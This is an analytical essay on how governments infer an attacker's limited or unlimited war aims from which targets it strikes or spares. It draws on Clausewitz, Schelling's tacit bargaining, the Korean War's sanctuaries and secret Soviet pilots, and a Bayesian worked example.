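# Target choice as a signal of limited military aims

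## What it means to read an enemy's aims from its targets

Target choice is the decision about which of an enemy's forces, buildings and people to attack and which to leave alone. A government under attack can rarely see its enemy's plans, so it infers the enemy's aims from the targets hit. It may bargain if it concludes that the enemy wants only a strip of borderland, but a government that expects to be overthrown has little to bargain with and strong reason to keep fighting.

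Suppose an air force drops forty bombs on a neighboring country in one night. If all forty hit a radar site near the border, the neighbor loses part of its air defense, and its ministers have good reason to worry, since air forces often disable radars to clear a path for later raids. Still, the ministers can explain the strike without supposing that the attacker wants to remove them from power. It may have wanted to fly safely or to punish the army. If the bombs instead hit the power plants that supply the capital, hospitals and water pumps have to run on generators, and a purely military explanation is much harder to find. The ministers will start to ask whether the enemy means to bring down the government, or to make ordinary life unbearable until the government gives in.

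The ministers could be wrong both times. The radar strike might be the start of a war of conquest, and the country that bombed the power plants might want only a disputed valley.

The question now covers artificial intelligence because data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems, came under attack in the Gulf during the Iran war of 2026. Strategists have also proposed that states deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

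### Limited and unlimited aims

The distinction between limited and unlimited aims comes from a note that the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote in July 1827 while revising *On War*. In one kind of war the object is to overthrow the enemy, either by destroying it politically or by disarming it and forcing it to accept peace on the victor's terms. In the other the object is "merely to make some conquests on the frontiers of his country", which the winner keeps or trades away in peace negotiations. Limited aims therefore leave the enemy's state, government and means of survival intact, while unlimited aims include its overthrow, disarmament or permanent subjection.

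Clausewitz added that one kind of war can turn into the other, which makes it harder for the victim to infer the attacker's aims. An attacker that wanted a province in March may want the capital by June, even if the targets it spared in March accurately reflected its aims at the time.

Attackers are also poor judges of which kind of war they are planning. In *Clausewitz's Categories of War*, Bassford describes three briefers from the US National War College who presented a plan to transform the balance of power in the Middle East and set off an explosion of democracy there, and called these "limited objectives." Two of them had taught the college's course on the theory of war, which included classes on limited war. The region's governments would hardly have seen these aims as limited.

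Limits on aims are separate from limits on conduct, and a war often has one without the other. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study of escalation for the US Air Force, points out that nearly all wars are limited in some way. Even in the worst periods of the Second World War, when the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, most belligerents respected neutral territory, exempted some types of target and kept certain weapons out of use. A victim would therefore be wrong to conclude that an enemy wants little just because it has spared something.

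### From effect to motive

Correspondent inference theory offers an explanation for why ministers who have lost electricity suspect wider aims than ministers who have lost a radar. The psychologist Edward Jones developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and the political scientist Max Abrahms applied it to terrorism in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). It holds that people tend to infer a person's motive from the consequences of what the person did. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close the door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. Such inferences are quick and often right, but they go wrong when an act has effects that the actor did not want for their own sake, as much wartime violence does.

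Abrahms applied the theory to groups that attack civilians to win concessions. The public in the attacked country sees grief, mass fear and a shrinking economy, and concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, whatever they have demanded. His clearest case is Russia. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, Chechen guerrillas fought Russian troops, mostly in Chechnya. Russians generally understood that the guerrillas wanted independence, and about 70 percent opposed the war. In September 1999 three bombs at apartment buildings killed 229 civilians, and the Kremlin blamed Chechens. In polls after the bombings, only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. Russians had earlier preferred an independent Chechnya to war by two to one, and now they preferred war by about the same margin. Abrahms reads the specialists as saying that the Chechen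 goal had not changed.

The American reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001 followed the same pattern. Osama bin Laden had published his demands, which concerned US troops in the Persian Gulf and US support for Israel and for certain Muslim rulers. In one poll, only 15 percent of Americans agreed that US foreign policy was part of the reason for al-Qaida's violence. President George W. Bush made a correspondent inference when he told a conference in Warsaw that the world had seen the terrorists' true nature "in the nature of their attacks".

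Abrahms counted 42 policy objectives among the 28 groups on the State Department's terrorist list and found that the groups achieved about 7 percent of them. All the successes came from groups that attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilian ones. *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms 2012) reported the same pattern across 125 campaigns, after controlling for other tactical differences. These results are decent evidence that target choice affects whether governments give way.

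The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Vladimir Putin was telling Russians to think of the Chechens as terrorists, so the polls reflect his message as well as the bombings, and investigators never definitively established who planted the bombs. Bin Laden may also have wanted more than his published demands, in which case the American inference looks less like an error. And these were all groups without a state. A government has ambassadors, a public record and territory to lose, so its enemy can judge its aims from more than its targets.

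Still, people should be similarly inclined to draw this inference when a state carries out the attack. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. One warehouse was about 30 miles from Moscow. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* notes that the strikes brought the war home to Russian citizens, partly because the warehouses were civilian sites with no apparent connection to the fighting. Correspondent inference theory predicts that Russians would see such a strike more as proof that Ukraine wants to hurt them than as a step toward recovering Ukrainian land.

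### Coercion and brute force

The same bomb can serve two purposes, which Thomas Schelling called brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force takes, holds, expels or disarms by overcoming the enemy's strength. Coercion influences the enemy's choices by inflicting or threatening pain that the enemy can stop or avoid by complying. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Soldiers who hunted the Comanches to exterminate them were using brute force, while soldiers who raided villages to make the survivors behave were using coercion. The two might have looked much the same to the people in the villages.

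People in the same capital can also see the purpose of an attack differently. Schelling notes that Londoners in 1940 saw German bombs as pure violence and a reason to panic, while Churchill saw them as a source of inefficiency that made people late for work. A few casualties were not going to coerce him.

Coercion, unlike brute force, works only if the victim knows what the attacker wants and believes that giving it will end the harm. Schelling argued that a threat needs this matching assurance, spoken or not, because a victim who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. A government that believes its enemy wants to overthrow it will discount any promise attached to a bombing campaign, so the bombing will fail as coercion, however painful it is. Abrahms gives the same explanation for why attacks on civilians win so little.

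Many of the people who choose targets do not think of them as signals. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that military professionals associate the word "coercion" with blackmail, and that few officers see killing and dying as merely a way to communicate. So a planner may pick a target because it is in range and the weather is clear, while the government under attack looks for a message in the choice.

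Nuclear strategists distinguish counterforce strikes, which hit an enemy's weapons and forces, from countervalue strikes, which hit its cities and economy. Counterforce strikes do not always signal limited aims. Clausewitz counted disarming the enemy as a form of overthrow, and a strike on a country's nuclear forces may look like the first step toward that. According to RAND, American analysts debated for decades whether Soviet leaders would feel more threatened by nuclear attacks on their nuclear forces or on their economic infrastructure, and never settled the question. Military targets can also include much more than missiles. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the United States should stop targeting its adversaries' nuclear forces, the command systems behind them and their leadership. Leaders who are themselves targets are unlikely to believe that the other side's aims are limited.

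### Three messages of a spared target

Target restraint means leaving alone a target that one could strike and has some reason to strike. From the ground, a power plant that the enemy chose to spare looks the same as one the enemy never considered, so the people inside can interpret its survival in more than one way.

An attacker may spare targets to signal that its aims are limited. An army that takes a border district but leaves the capital's grid, bridges and ministries standing is acting as we would expect if it wanted the district and a neighboring government still able to cede it.

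An attacker that spares a valued target may instead mean "this is next if you do not comply." A target spared to preserve that threat is called a hostage target. Schelling's example is Mexico City, which American troops captured in 1847 and left largely unharmed. The United States then traded the city for everything it wanted from the war. The Mexican government already knew what could happen to its capital, because earlier that year General Winfield Scott had bombarded Vera Cruz until it surrendered and had refused a truce that would have let women and children leave.

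Small Wars Journal's *Coercive Signaling, Cognitive Warfare, or Total War* (2026) applies the same logic to water supplies in the US-Israeli war with Iran. A limited attack on a desalination plant, which makes drinking water from seawater, may leave reserve capacity untouched. The damage is small, but governments and residents start to ask how long the reserve would last and whether anyone could make repairs under continuing attack. The attacker keeps this leverage by leaving most of the system intact.

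A target held hostage is very weak evidence of how much the attacker wants. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling comments that the violence Germany held in reserve still made the Danes submit. Anyone who took Denmark's undamaged towns as a sign of limited aims would have misjudged Germany, which was occupying the country.

The remaining possibility is that a spared target carries no message, because the attacker could not hit it or did not care to. For most of the First World War, the Allies could not do decisive harm to German civilians because the German army stood in the way. Schelling attributes this to technology and geography, not mercy. Indifference can also leave a target untouched, as when an air force short of bombs skips a textile mill without considering what the mill's owners might conclude.

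A government that mistakes a hostage target for an exempt one will miss the demand that came with it. One that mistakes an exempt target for a hostage may infer an ultimatum that nobody issued, and strike first. A government that mistakes inability for restraint will feel betrayed when the enemy becomes able to strike. Something close to this happened in Bosnia in 1995, when NATO was bombing the Bosnian Serb army. NATO attacked air defenses in the east of the country first, and moved on to the west as a matter of course once it had enough aircraft. RAND reports that the Serbs took the move as a deliberate and serious escalation. They had mistaken a shortage of aircraft for a deliberate limit. It is therefore worth asking which of the three messages the victim inferred in any limited campaign, from Korea in 1950 to Iran in 2026, though resolve and military strength also affect how such a campaign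 ends.

### Other ways to show limits

Target choice is only one way a state can show restraint. It can also do so through what it announces, the weapons it uses, and the scale and duration of its attacks. Confining attacks to one territory is another, long-standing limit. Breaking any of these limits can count as escalation, which RAND defines as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a research center in The Hague, likewise defines the threshold by how the other side sees it, so the attacker does not decide whether a strike was an escalation.

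The choice of weapon can affect how an enemy reads a strike more than the choice of target. Late in the same 1995 campaign, American ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defense site in western Bosnia. The site was an ordinary military target, and planners chose the missile only because it suited the job. But cruise missiles had not been used before in that war, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders read the strike as a major escalation. Allies can also disagree about what a weapon signals. Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters during the campaign because it thought them too escalatory. This baffled US commanders, who saw little difference between a bomb dropped from an F-117 and the same bomb dropped from an F-16.

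The scale of an attack can matter less than one would expect. The first firebombing of Tokyo, in March 1945, caused more death and damage than any later air attack of the war, including Hiroshima, yet both American and Japanese leaders treated the atomic bomb as the start of a new phase. A gradual increase in attacks may not register as a change at all. American submarines went from sinking very little to destroying Japan's economy, and no single step changed the terms of the war.

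Statements are weaker evidence of an enemy's aims than its targets, but they can still matter. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons. According to RAND, the warning set a threshold and deterred him from crossing it. Bin Laden's statements, however, did not limit the aims Americans inferred from September 11. The difference seems to be whether conduct matches the words. A public promise to spare civilians is easier to believe from a state that has so far avoided bombing them.

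The victim judges an attack by its target, scale and location together, and these can point to different aims. In June 2026 the United States struck what it described as Iranian surveillance, communications and air-defense systems, and Iranian authorities alleged that drinking-water reservoirs were also damaged. Iran answered with missiles and drones against American military targets, apparently on a scale calibrated to avoid a larger fight. Its choice of targets and the scale of its reply showed restraint. But the American bases were in Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan, and as Small Wars Journal points out, the reply widened the confrontation by exposing those governments and their populations to it.

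## Limits both sides can recognize: thresholds and the Korean War

Iran's reply of June 2026 was small, but it landed in three other countries, and a small attack across a border often alarms people more than a large one that doesn't cross it. Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on limits if each limit is simple and conspicuous enough that each side can count on the other to have noticed it. He called this tacit bargaining, meaning that the two sides reach a shared limit through conduct, without an explicit agreement. His main example was the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, in which American and Chinese armies fought each other for more than two years while both governments left valuable targets alone.

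### Guessing the same line

The theory grew out of puzzles that Schelling gave to an informal sample. In one, two players who cannot talk must each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, the first player wins $3 and the second $2. If both choose tails, the prizes swap, and if the choices differ, neither player gets anything. Sixteen of 22 first players chose heads. So did 15 of 22 second players, although they would have won more if both had chosen tails, because they expected the first players to choose heads. If every player had chosen the side that offered them $3, no one would have won anything.

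In another puzzle, closer to war, two commanders each want as much of a map as they can get without a fight. Each must pick a line in advance and send troops to hold it. The troops will fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap, so the commanders have to pick the same line. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along the river on the map. The 15 players who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them matched. Two players drawn at random from opposite sides would both have chosen the river about 40 percent of the time.

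The river is a focal point, an outcome that parties who cannot communicate both expect because it stands out. A focal point need not be fair, and the commander who gets the worse bank accepts it because his opponent would never guess the line he would prefer. Players chose the river over a road because the map had several roads, and neither player could tell which one the other had in mind.

People find it harder to coordinate on a subtle focal point when they have more details to consider. Schelling asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without talking, and most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an even split instead. War involves many more details than a questionnaire, so we should expect only crude limits to hold.

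The players in these games gained only if their choices matched, whereas a general who thinks he is winning may prefer no limit at all. Schelling thought his analysis showed where to look for a tacit agreement but gave little idea of how likely one was. He found his own argument that war could stay limited less persuasive than the facts that the Korean War had stayed limited and that the belligerents of the Second World War had not used gas.

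### "No gas" and "a little gas"

Schelling concluded from the puzzles that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a limit that differs only in degree gives neither side a reason to stop at one point instead of the next. He returned to this rule in "The Idiom of Military Action", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints at length. The European belligerents of the Second World War had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons. In Schelling's view, the treaty only supplied a rule that each side could keep if it chose to, and the fear of retaliation in kind enforced it.

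Suppose Britain had decided to use a little gas, only against German troops landing on British beaches. The Germans would have had to guess the rule behind it. Perhaps gas was now acceptable for defenders, or against soldiers anywhere, or in small amounts. A German commander who guessed "against soldiers anywhere" might then have gassed British troops in North Africa, believing that he was keeping to the British rule, and the British would have seen an escalation. Each side would have thought the other was cheating, with no time to try out another rule. A rule of "no gas" avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret it, and everyone can see that a single gas shell breaks it.

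Schelling's summary leaves out an exception. Japan used gas in China, against an army that could not retaliate with gas. The line between gas and no gas was as clear there as in Europe. Both sides can use a conspicuous line to see where to stop, but they also need a reason to stop, which in Europe was the prospect of being gassed in return.

Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. If ten are acceptable, there is no obvious reason to rule out an eleventh, and if a bridge may be bombed, there is no obvious reason to spare an airfield that matters almost as much. Schelling thought that no limit on the size of nuclear weapons or on their targets would be obvious enough to go unstated, except for using none at all. He saw the same logic in American help for the French war in Indochina, where Washington sent material but not people. It could have added aircraft and made clear that it meant aircraft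 only, but it could hardly have sent some infantry and persuaded anyone that no more would follow.

This also explains why states keep to limits that do not suit them. A side that breaks a limit cannot be sure that both sides will settle on a new one in time, so it may prefer to lose a little within the old one.

Richard Smoke called these lines "saliencies" in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), a study of five wars from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War. A saliency is an objective feature of the situation that all parties notice and that has a clear break in it, so that a state is plainly on one side or the other. Smoke defined escalation as a step of any size that crosses a saliency. By this definition, a tenfold increase in bombing inside the old area may not be an escalation, but sending one plane over a new border is. RAND's later definition is looser because a threshold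 counts even if only one participant considers it significant.

Morton Halperin, in *Limited War in the Nuclear Age* (1963), distinguished two ways a local war might outgrow its limits: "expansion", in which the two sides step up the fighting by stages, and "explosion", in which one of them launches its strategic nuclear forces and the local war becomes a general one. He put more weight than Schelling did on what each government wanted from the war and how much it feared a nuclear one. This matters for Korea, where the armies crossed one of several conspicuous lines on the map.

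### What each side left alone in Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. By October the UN force was driving north toward China. Chinese armies then entered the war and pushed the UN force back. By the middle of 1951 the front had settled near the middle of the peninsula, where it stayed through two years of truce talks.

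A sanctuary is an area or class of targets that a belligerent leaves untouched. Bellamy (2012), in *Sanctuary in the Korean War*, points out that sanctuaries used to be places an army could not reach, such as the Spanish mountains where Napoleon's generals lost track of the guerrillas. In Korea, the Chinese and North Koreans supplied their front from Manchuria, the Chinese region across the Yalu River from North Korea. The United States had the aircraft to bomb Manchuria, but its political leaders forbade it. Bellamy attributes the ban to Washington's worry that a wider war in Asia would bring on a war with the Soviet Union in Europe.

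The communist side also had military reasons to attack the targets it spared, which included air bases in Japan and the port of Pusan. According to the U.S. Air Force, most American bombers and fighters flew from Japan in July 1950, and the F-80 jets had so little spare fuel that they could stay over Korea only briefly. Most of the UN force's supplies came through Pusan, in the far southeast.

| Target | Who spared it | What happened later |
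|---|---|---|
| Manchuria and the rest of China | United States | No bombing campaign, though American fighter pilots sometimes chased enemy jets across the Yalu |
| The Chinese half of the Yalu bridges | United States | Off limits throughout |
| Rashin, a port near the Soviet border | United States | Bombers returned in August 1951 |
| Power plants on the Yalu | United States | Raids from June 1952 |
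| Irrigation dams | United States | Raids from May 1953 |
| Air bases in Japan | Communist side | No attack |
| Port of Pusan | Communist side | No bombing |
| Ships at sea | Communist side | Little beyond mines and shore batteries |

Schelling slightly overstated the communist side's restraint when he wrote that it bombed nothing in South Korea. Small biplanes raided airfields around Seoul at night and destroyed an American jet on the ground in June 1951. Within the limits, the fighting was as savage as in either world war, and American bombing left most North Korean cities in ruins.

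The Yalu was a good focal point because it was both a river and a national border, and each is a conspicuous line. The limit was awkward to apply to the bridges across it. In November 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, let General Douglas MacArthur bomb the Korean end of the bridges but not the Chinese end, so pilots had to aim at half a bridge without flying over the other half. The Joint Chiefs also barred him from bombing the dams and power plants on the river.

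No clear line protected Rashin. The Joint Chiefs took the port off the target list in September 1950 because it was less than twenty miles from the Soviet border, but twenty miles is no more natural a limit than ten. Less than a year later they sent the bombers back, and the Soviet Union did not respond with force. The border itself was a clearer limit. When two American jets mistakenly strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok in October 1950, Washington admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage.

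### China enters the war anyway

None of this kept China out of the war. In September 1950 the UN force drove the North Korean army back toward the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that had divided Korea since 1945, when American officials proposed it as the place where Soviet troops should halt. Washington then decided to cross it and unify the country. Bellamy argues that the original goal of repelling the invasion was compatible with avoiding a war with the Soviet Union, but that unifying Korea was not. On October 3 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials doubted both the ambassador and the threat. The first large Chinese units crossed the Yalu River into Korea on October 19.

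Schelling could find no American breach that released China from an understanding to stay out of the war. American bombers had broadly kept to their limits. He thought China entered out of tactical need, to keep the American army from conquering all of Korea. The sanctuary in Manchuria signaled that Washington did not want a war in China, but it did not show what Washington wanted in Korea, and China feared an American army on its border. Chinese leaders could see from the advance that the United States now meant to eliminate the North Korean state. That was an unlimited aim toward North Korea, even though American bombers were sparing Manchuria.

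The sanctuary for bases in China appears to have neither reassured China nor tempted it into the war. MacArthur later argued that China dared to enter because it knew its bases were safe. But Mao Zedong wrote, in a telegram he drafted to Stalin on October 2, that China had to be ready for the United States to bomb its major cities and industrial centers. Mao wanted Soviet air cover, so he had some motive to stress the danger, but he also went ahead when Stalin put off sending it.

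The UN force advanced past the waist, the narrow part of the peninsula north of the 38th parallel, though the waist would have been a better place to stop. Schelling thought that an advance to the waist would not necessarily have signaled a determination to go farther, because it was a conspicuous line with an obvious military advantage.

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* describes how Chinese troops hid so well on the march that American reconnaissance aircraft did not find them before the fighting started. This gave China surprise on the battlefield, but it also left the Americans with no reason to believe its threat to intervene. Slantchev quotes Schelling's view that the UN Command might have been content with what it had already gained if China had entered early, openly and in force. If that is right, China might have stopped the American advance by showing its army, just as the United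 States might have prevented the Chinese attack by halting its own.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's writing on bargaining belongs to an American habit of substituting technique and military power for political insight. The criticism has some merit here, since Washington could have known every threshold on the map and still misjudged how a government that had just won a civil war would feel about American troops on the Yalu. But Schelling's theory was about how enemies find a limit once both want one, and in October 1950 the United States did not yet want one in Korea.

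The United States kept the sanctuary even after China entered the war, when doing so was harder. According to *Within Limits*, a US Air Force history of the war, China remained off limits to conventional as well as nuclear bombing even while American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other. Many officers hated this restriction. Before Korea, the air force had thought of air power mainly as a tool of total war, according to *Clipping the Eagle's Wings* (2013), a study of how the air war came to be limited. MacArthur called publicly for attacks on China, and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

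### Fewer aims and more targets

From mid-1951 Washington wanted a truce near the 38th parallel and had given up on unifying Korea by force, but its target list still grew. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the power raids records that the UN commander had been free to bomb North Korea's hydroelectric plants, except Suiho, since July 1951. Suiho was the largest of the plants, and its dam crossed the Yalu into China.

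The exception ended on June 23, 1952. According to Korean War Online, Navy dive bombers struck Suiho first, followed by 79 F-84 and 45 F-80 fighter-bombers. Over the next three days the air force flew more than 800 fighter-bomber sorties against the power system and the navy more than 500. Pilots reported heavy damage at Suiho. They put ten other plants out of service and did lesser damage to two more. North Korea had no electricity for two weeks, and power returned only gradually.

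More than 200 communist fighters were on airfields just across the Yalu, but they did not intervene. Many took off in a hurry and flew deeper into China, perhaps because their commanders feared that this time the Americans would not stop at the river. The Americans did stop there, although the raids cut the power available in northeast China by nearly a quarter. American bombers returned to Suiho in September. Bud Farrell, who flew in the war, insists in *Suiho* that the dam itself, whose collapse would have flooded both banks, was not the target.

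American aircraft attacked the irrigation dams last. On May 16, 1953, F-84s broke the Chasan Dam, 25 miles north of Pyongyang, and the flood washed out roads, railway tracks and two rail bridges, according to a caption in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Korean War* gallery. In mid-June, American aircraft bombed the Toksan and Kusong dams for several days. NK News cites a report that they hit Toksan twelve times on the last day. The air force justified the dam raids as attacks on railways, but the dams also stored water for the country's rice.

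These raids show the difficulty of inferring aims directly from targets. In November 1950 the United States was trying to abolish the North Korean state, but it spared Suiho, the country's biggest power plant, mostly to reassure China about the Yalu River. In June 1952 it wanted a truce, and it bombed Suiho to put pressure on the truce talks, which had stalled over the return of prisoners. An observer in Pyongyang who treated a longer target list as proof of wider aims would have concluded that American aims had expanded when they had in fact narrowed.

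It is hard to say whether the pressure worked. The armistice came thirteen months after the Suiho raid and about six weeks after the June dam raids, but Stalin had died in March 1953, and his successors wanted to end the war.

The Chinese border and the refusal to use nuclear weapons, the limits that held until the end of the war, are the ones Schelling's theory would identify. The power plants and dams had no comparable protection. Once American aircraft were bombing everything else in North Korea, a power station was just another permitted target. The final front line also fits the theory. Schelling noted that negotiators with time and lawyers could draw a line across Korea almost anywhere. The truce delegations had both, and they followed the armies' actual positions, which cross the 38th parallel at an angle.

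### The Soviet pilots

In 1966 Schelling mentioned people who believed that organized combat between American and Soviet troops was the last threshold before general war. He was right to doubt them, because such combat had already happened. Benjamin Arbitter's *Book Review* (2020) of *Secret Wars*, a 2018 book by the political scientist Austin Carson, recounts how former Soviet pilots and Soviet archives revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet airmen had fought American ones over Korea for two years. American documents released later showed that the US government had known and also kept the secret. One American who listened in on the radio traffic recalled in *Korean War*, an account of air force interception, that "we were fighting our own little war with the Soviets."

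To disguise their involvement, Soviet pilots flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Moscow ordered them to stay away from the sea and the front line, where the UN force might have captured them.

Carson's article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) treats secrecy as a way to create lasting limits. If Moscow had announced that its air force was fighting in Korea, Congress, the newspapers and the allies would have asked Truman how he planned to respond, and he would have found it hard to say he would do nothing. As long as Moscow kept quiet, Truman could know the truth and not act on it, and his own silence protected Moscow from the same pressure. A contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* adds that a rival can interpret secrecy as a sign that the intervention will stay limited, since a state preparing to go much further would have less reason to hide.

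Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, later said that the American government had kept quiet about the Soviet pilots because the public would have expected it to act, and nobody wanted a bigger war with the Soviets. This is almost exactly the mechanism Carson describes. The need to protect intelligence sources surely accounts for some of the secrecy too, since Washington knew about the pilots partly from intercepted radio traffic, and governments rarely reveal that they are listening.

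The idea that secrecy signals limits is weaker. China also entered Korea in secret, in October 1950, and then attacked with several hundred thousand men. The Americans could tell this apart from the secret Soviet intervention only by watching what came next. The Soviet pilots stayed over communist-held territory month after month, and that consistency was probably better evidence of a limit than their disguise.

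### Could the communist side have done more?

The communist side's restraint looks less impressive given its limited ability to reach the targets it spared. The U.S. Air Force's account says that its pilots shot down 20 North Korean aircraft in the first weeks and destroyed much of the rest on the ground. *Within Limits* claims that American control of the skies was so decisive that other UN forces could fight without fear of air attack. China's jets had a short range, and when China tried to build airfields inside North Korea in 1951, American bombers wrecked them. For most of the war, then, neither China nor North Korea had a realistic way to bomb Pusan, let alone Japan.

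The Soviet Union had bombers and submarines in the Far East, and its pilots were already in the war, but Stalin kept them over North Korea and the Yalu. American commanders believed that this restraint made a large difference. In secret testimony to the senators investigating MacArthur's dismissal, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the enemy had not used its air power against American front-line troops, ports or bases in Japan. The Diplomat's *Why the Korean War Remained Limited* (2016) concludes from the testimony that senior American officers obsessed over the potential for communist escalation. They had a crowded port and a string of crowded airfields to lose. Their belief that the Soviet Union could hit them was enough to keep the Americans to their side of the bargain.

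So "restraint on both sides" fairly describes the United States and the Soviet Union, but it describes China less well and North Korea hardly at all. North Korea started the war to overthrow the government in Seoul, yet it spared Japan and, after the first months, nearly everything in the South behind the front. An American official who took this as evidence of limited aims would have made the same mistake as the Bosnian Serbs in 1995.

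## When a spared target is evidence of limited aims

The argument that a spared target shows limited aims has four premises: the attacker could have hit the target, it had a reason to, it held back because its aims are limited, and the victim knows all this. If any of these is false, the victim learns little from the omission.

### How the premises fail

If a country's main oil refinery is still running after a week of air raids, the attacker may have been unable to hit it. Its aircraft may lack the range, cloud may have covered the coast all week, or the refinery's air defenses may be too dense. A command bunker may likewise survive because the attacker never found it. The victim can test some of these explanations. It knows its own weather, and if enemy bombers passed over the refinery on their way to an airfield, they probably could have hit it. It knows much less about the enemy's stock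 of bombs, so a shortage is harder to rule out.

The attacker may also have seen no point in hitting the refinery. Bombs are scarce, every raid risks a crew, and a refinery that mostly supplies heating oil may rank below many other targets. An attacker that means to conquer the country even has a reason to protect the refinery, because it expects to own it. When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove its government, American and British troops rushed to seize the southern oil fields before Iraqi forces could set them on fire. An Iraqi minister who took the intact wells as a sign of limited aims would have been wrong, since the government fell about three weeks later.

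An attacker that is able to hit a refinery and wants to may still hold back for reasons unrelated to its aims. An ally that supplies its weapons may object, as the United States did before Israel struck Iran in October 2024 and left the oil and nuclear sites alone. Military lawyers may advise that the refinery is a civilian object, or that a fire there would kill too many people nearby. The attacker may fear retaliation against its own refineries. It may be sparing the refinery so that it can threaten to strike it later, or waiting until it has destroyed the air defenses and can bomb more safely. Any of these motives could apply whether the attacker wants a border district or the whole country.

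Finally, the victim may not know why the refinery survived. The victim's ministers cannot see that a president refused a general's request to bomb it. The attacker can tell them so, but it has a strong incentive to claim restraint even if bad weather prevented the strike.

The victim can rarely rule out all these explanations, but it only needs to estimate how often an attacker with unlimited aims would also have spared the refinery.

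### How far belief should move

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns that estimate into a number. Imagine 200 wars that look alike on the first day. In 100 of them the attacker has limited aims and in the other 100 it has unlimited aims, so the victim's starting belief that the aims are limited, called the prior, is 0.5. Suppose a limited attacker spares the oil with probability 0.9 and an unlimited one with probability 0.1. The oil survives in 90 of the limited wars and 10 of the unlimited ones. A victim whose oil has survived is therefore in one of 100 wars, 90 of them limited, and its belief should rise to 0.90. As a formula:

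P(limited, given that the oil survived) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

Now suppose an ally is pressing the attacker to leave the oil alone, so that even an unlimited attacker spares it with probability 0.7. The oil survives in 90 limited wars and 70 unlimited ones, so the probability that a war is limited, given that the oil was spared, is only 90/160, or 0.56. The limited attacker behaves as before, but sparing the oil is now much weaker evidence of limited aims because an unlimited attacker is almost as likely to do it.

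The victim may not know whether the ally is pressing. If it thinks the chances are even, it should use the average of 0.1 and 0.7, which is 0.4.

| What the victim believes about the ally | Chance that an unlimited attacker spares the oil | Belief in limited aims if the oil survives | Belief in limited aims if the attacker hits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Even odds of pressure | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
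| Certain pressure | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, where the victim is sure of the ally's pressure, a spared refinery raises the victim's belief in limited aims by 6 points, while a bombed one lowers it by 25. An attacker under outside pressure can therefore lose much more trust by bombing than it can gain by holding back.

An ally that forbade the raid on Monday will probably still forbid it on Thursday, in which case ten quiet nights are little better evidence than one. If each night were instead an independent test, with the probabilities in the bottom row, ten quiet nights would raise the victim's belief to about 0.93. The victim would learn more from a single night after the ally had dropped its objection.

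Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes a similar argument about states that are gaining power. While such a state is weak, it has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever its aims, so its cooperation is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. American observers faced this problem with China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but it would have behaved much the same way if it had wanted to, since cooperation let it keep growing without provoking opposition. An attacker in an air war often gains power in a similar way, but over weeks. As it destroys the enemy's defenses, it has less to fear from hitting the next target, so a refinery it still spares in the sixth week is better evidence of limited aims than one it spares in the first.

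All these figures depend on the prior, so two ministers who agree about every raid can still reach opposite conclusions. A government that initially gives limited aims only a 0.1 chance would raise that to 0.50 if its oil survived without any pressure from an ally, but only to 0.125 if such pressure were certain.

### Signals, indices and costs

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of evidence about a state's intentions in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. A signal is conduct meant to convey an intention, and a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is evidence so closely tied to what a state wants or is able to do that the state would find it hard to fake. A general's announcement that he will stop at the river is a signal. His army's lack of bridging equipment is an index, though a general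 who knows the enemy is looking for such equipment may hide some.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) argued that cost makes a signal harder to fake, and described two ways to add it. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that he faces only if he breaks his word, usually public anger at home. In either case, the cost is evidence only if it deters a dishonest state more than an honest one. The idea of tying hands owes much to Schelling, who worked in the 1950s on how the United States could make its threats to defend distant allies believable (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

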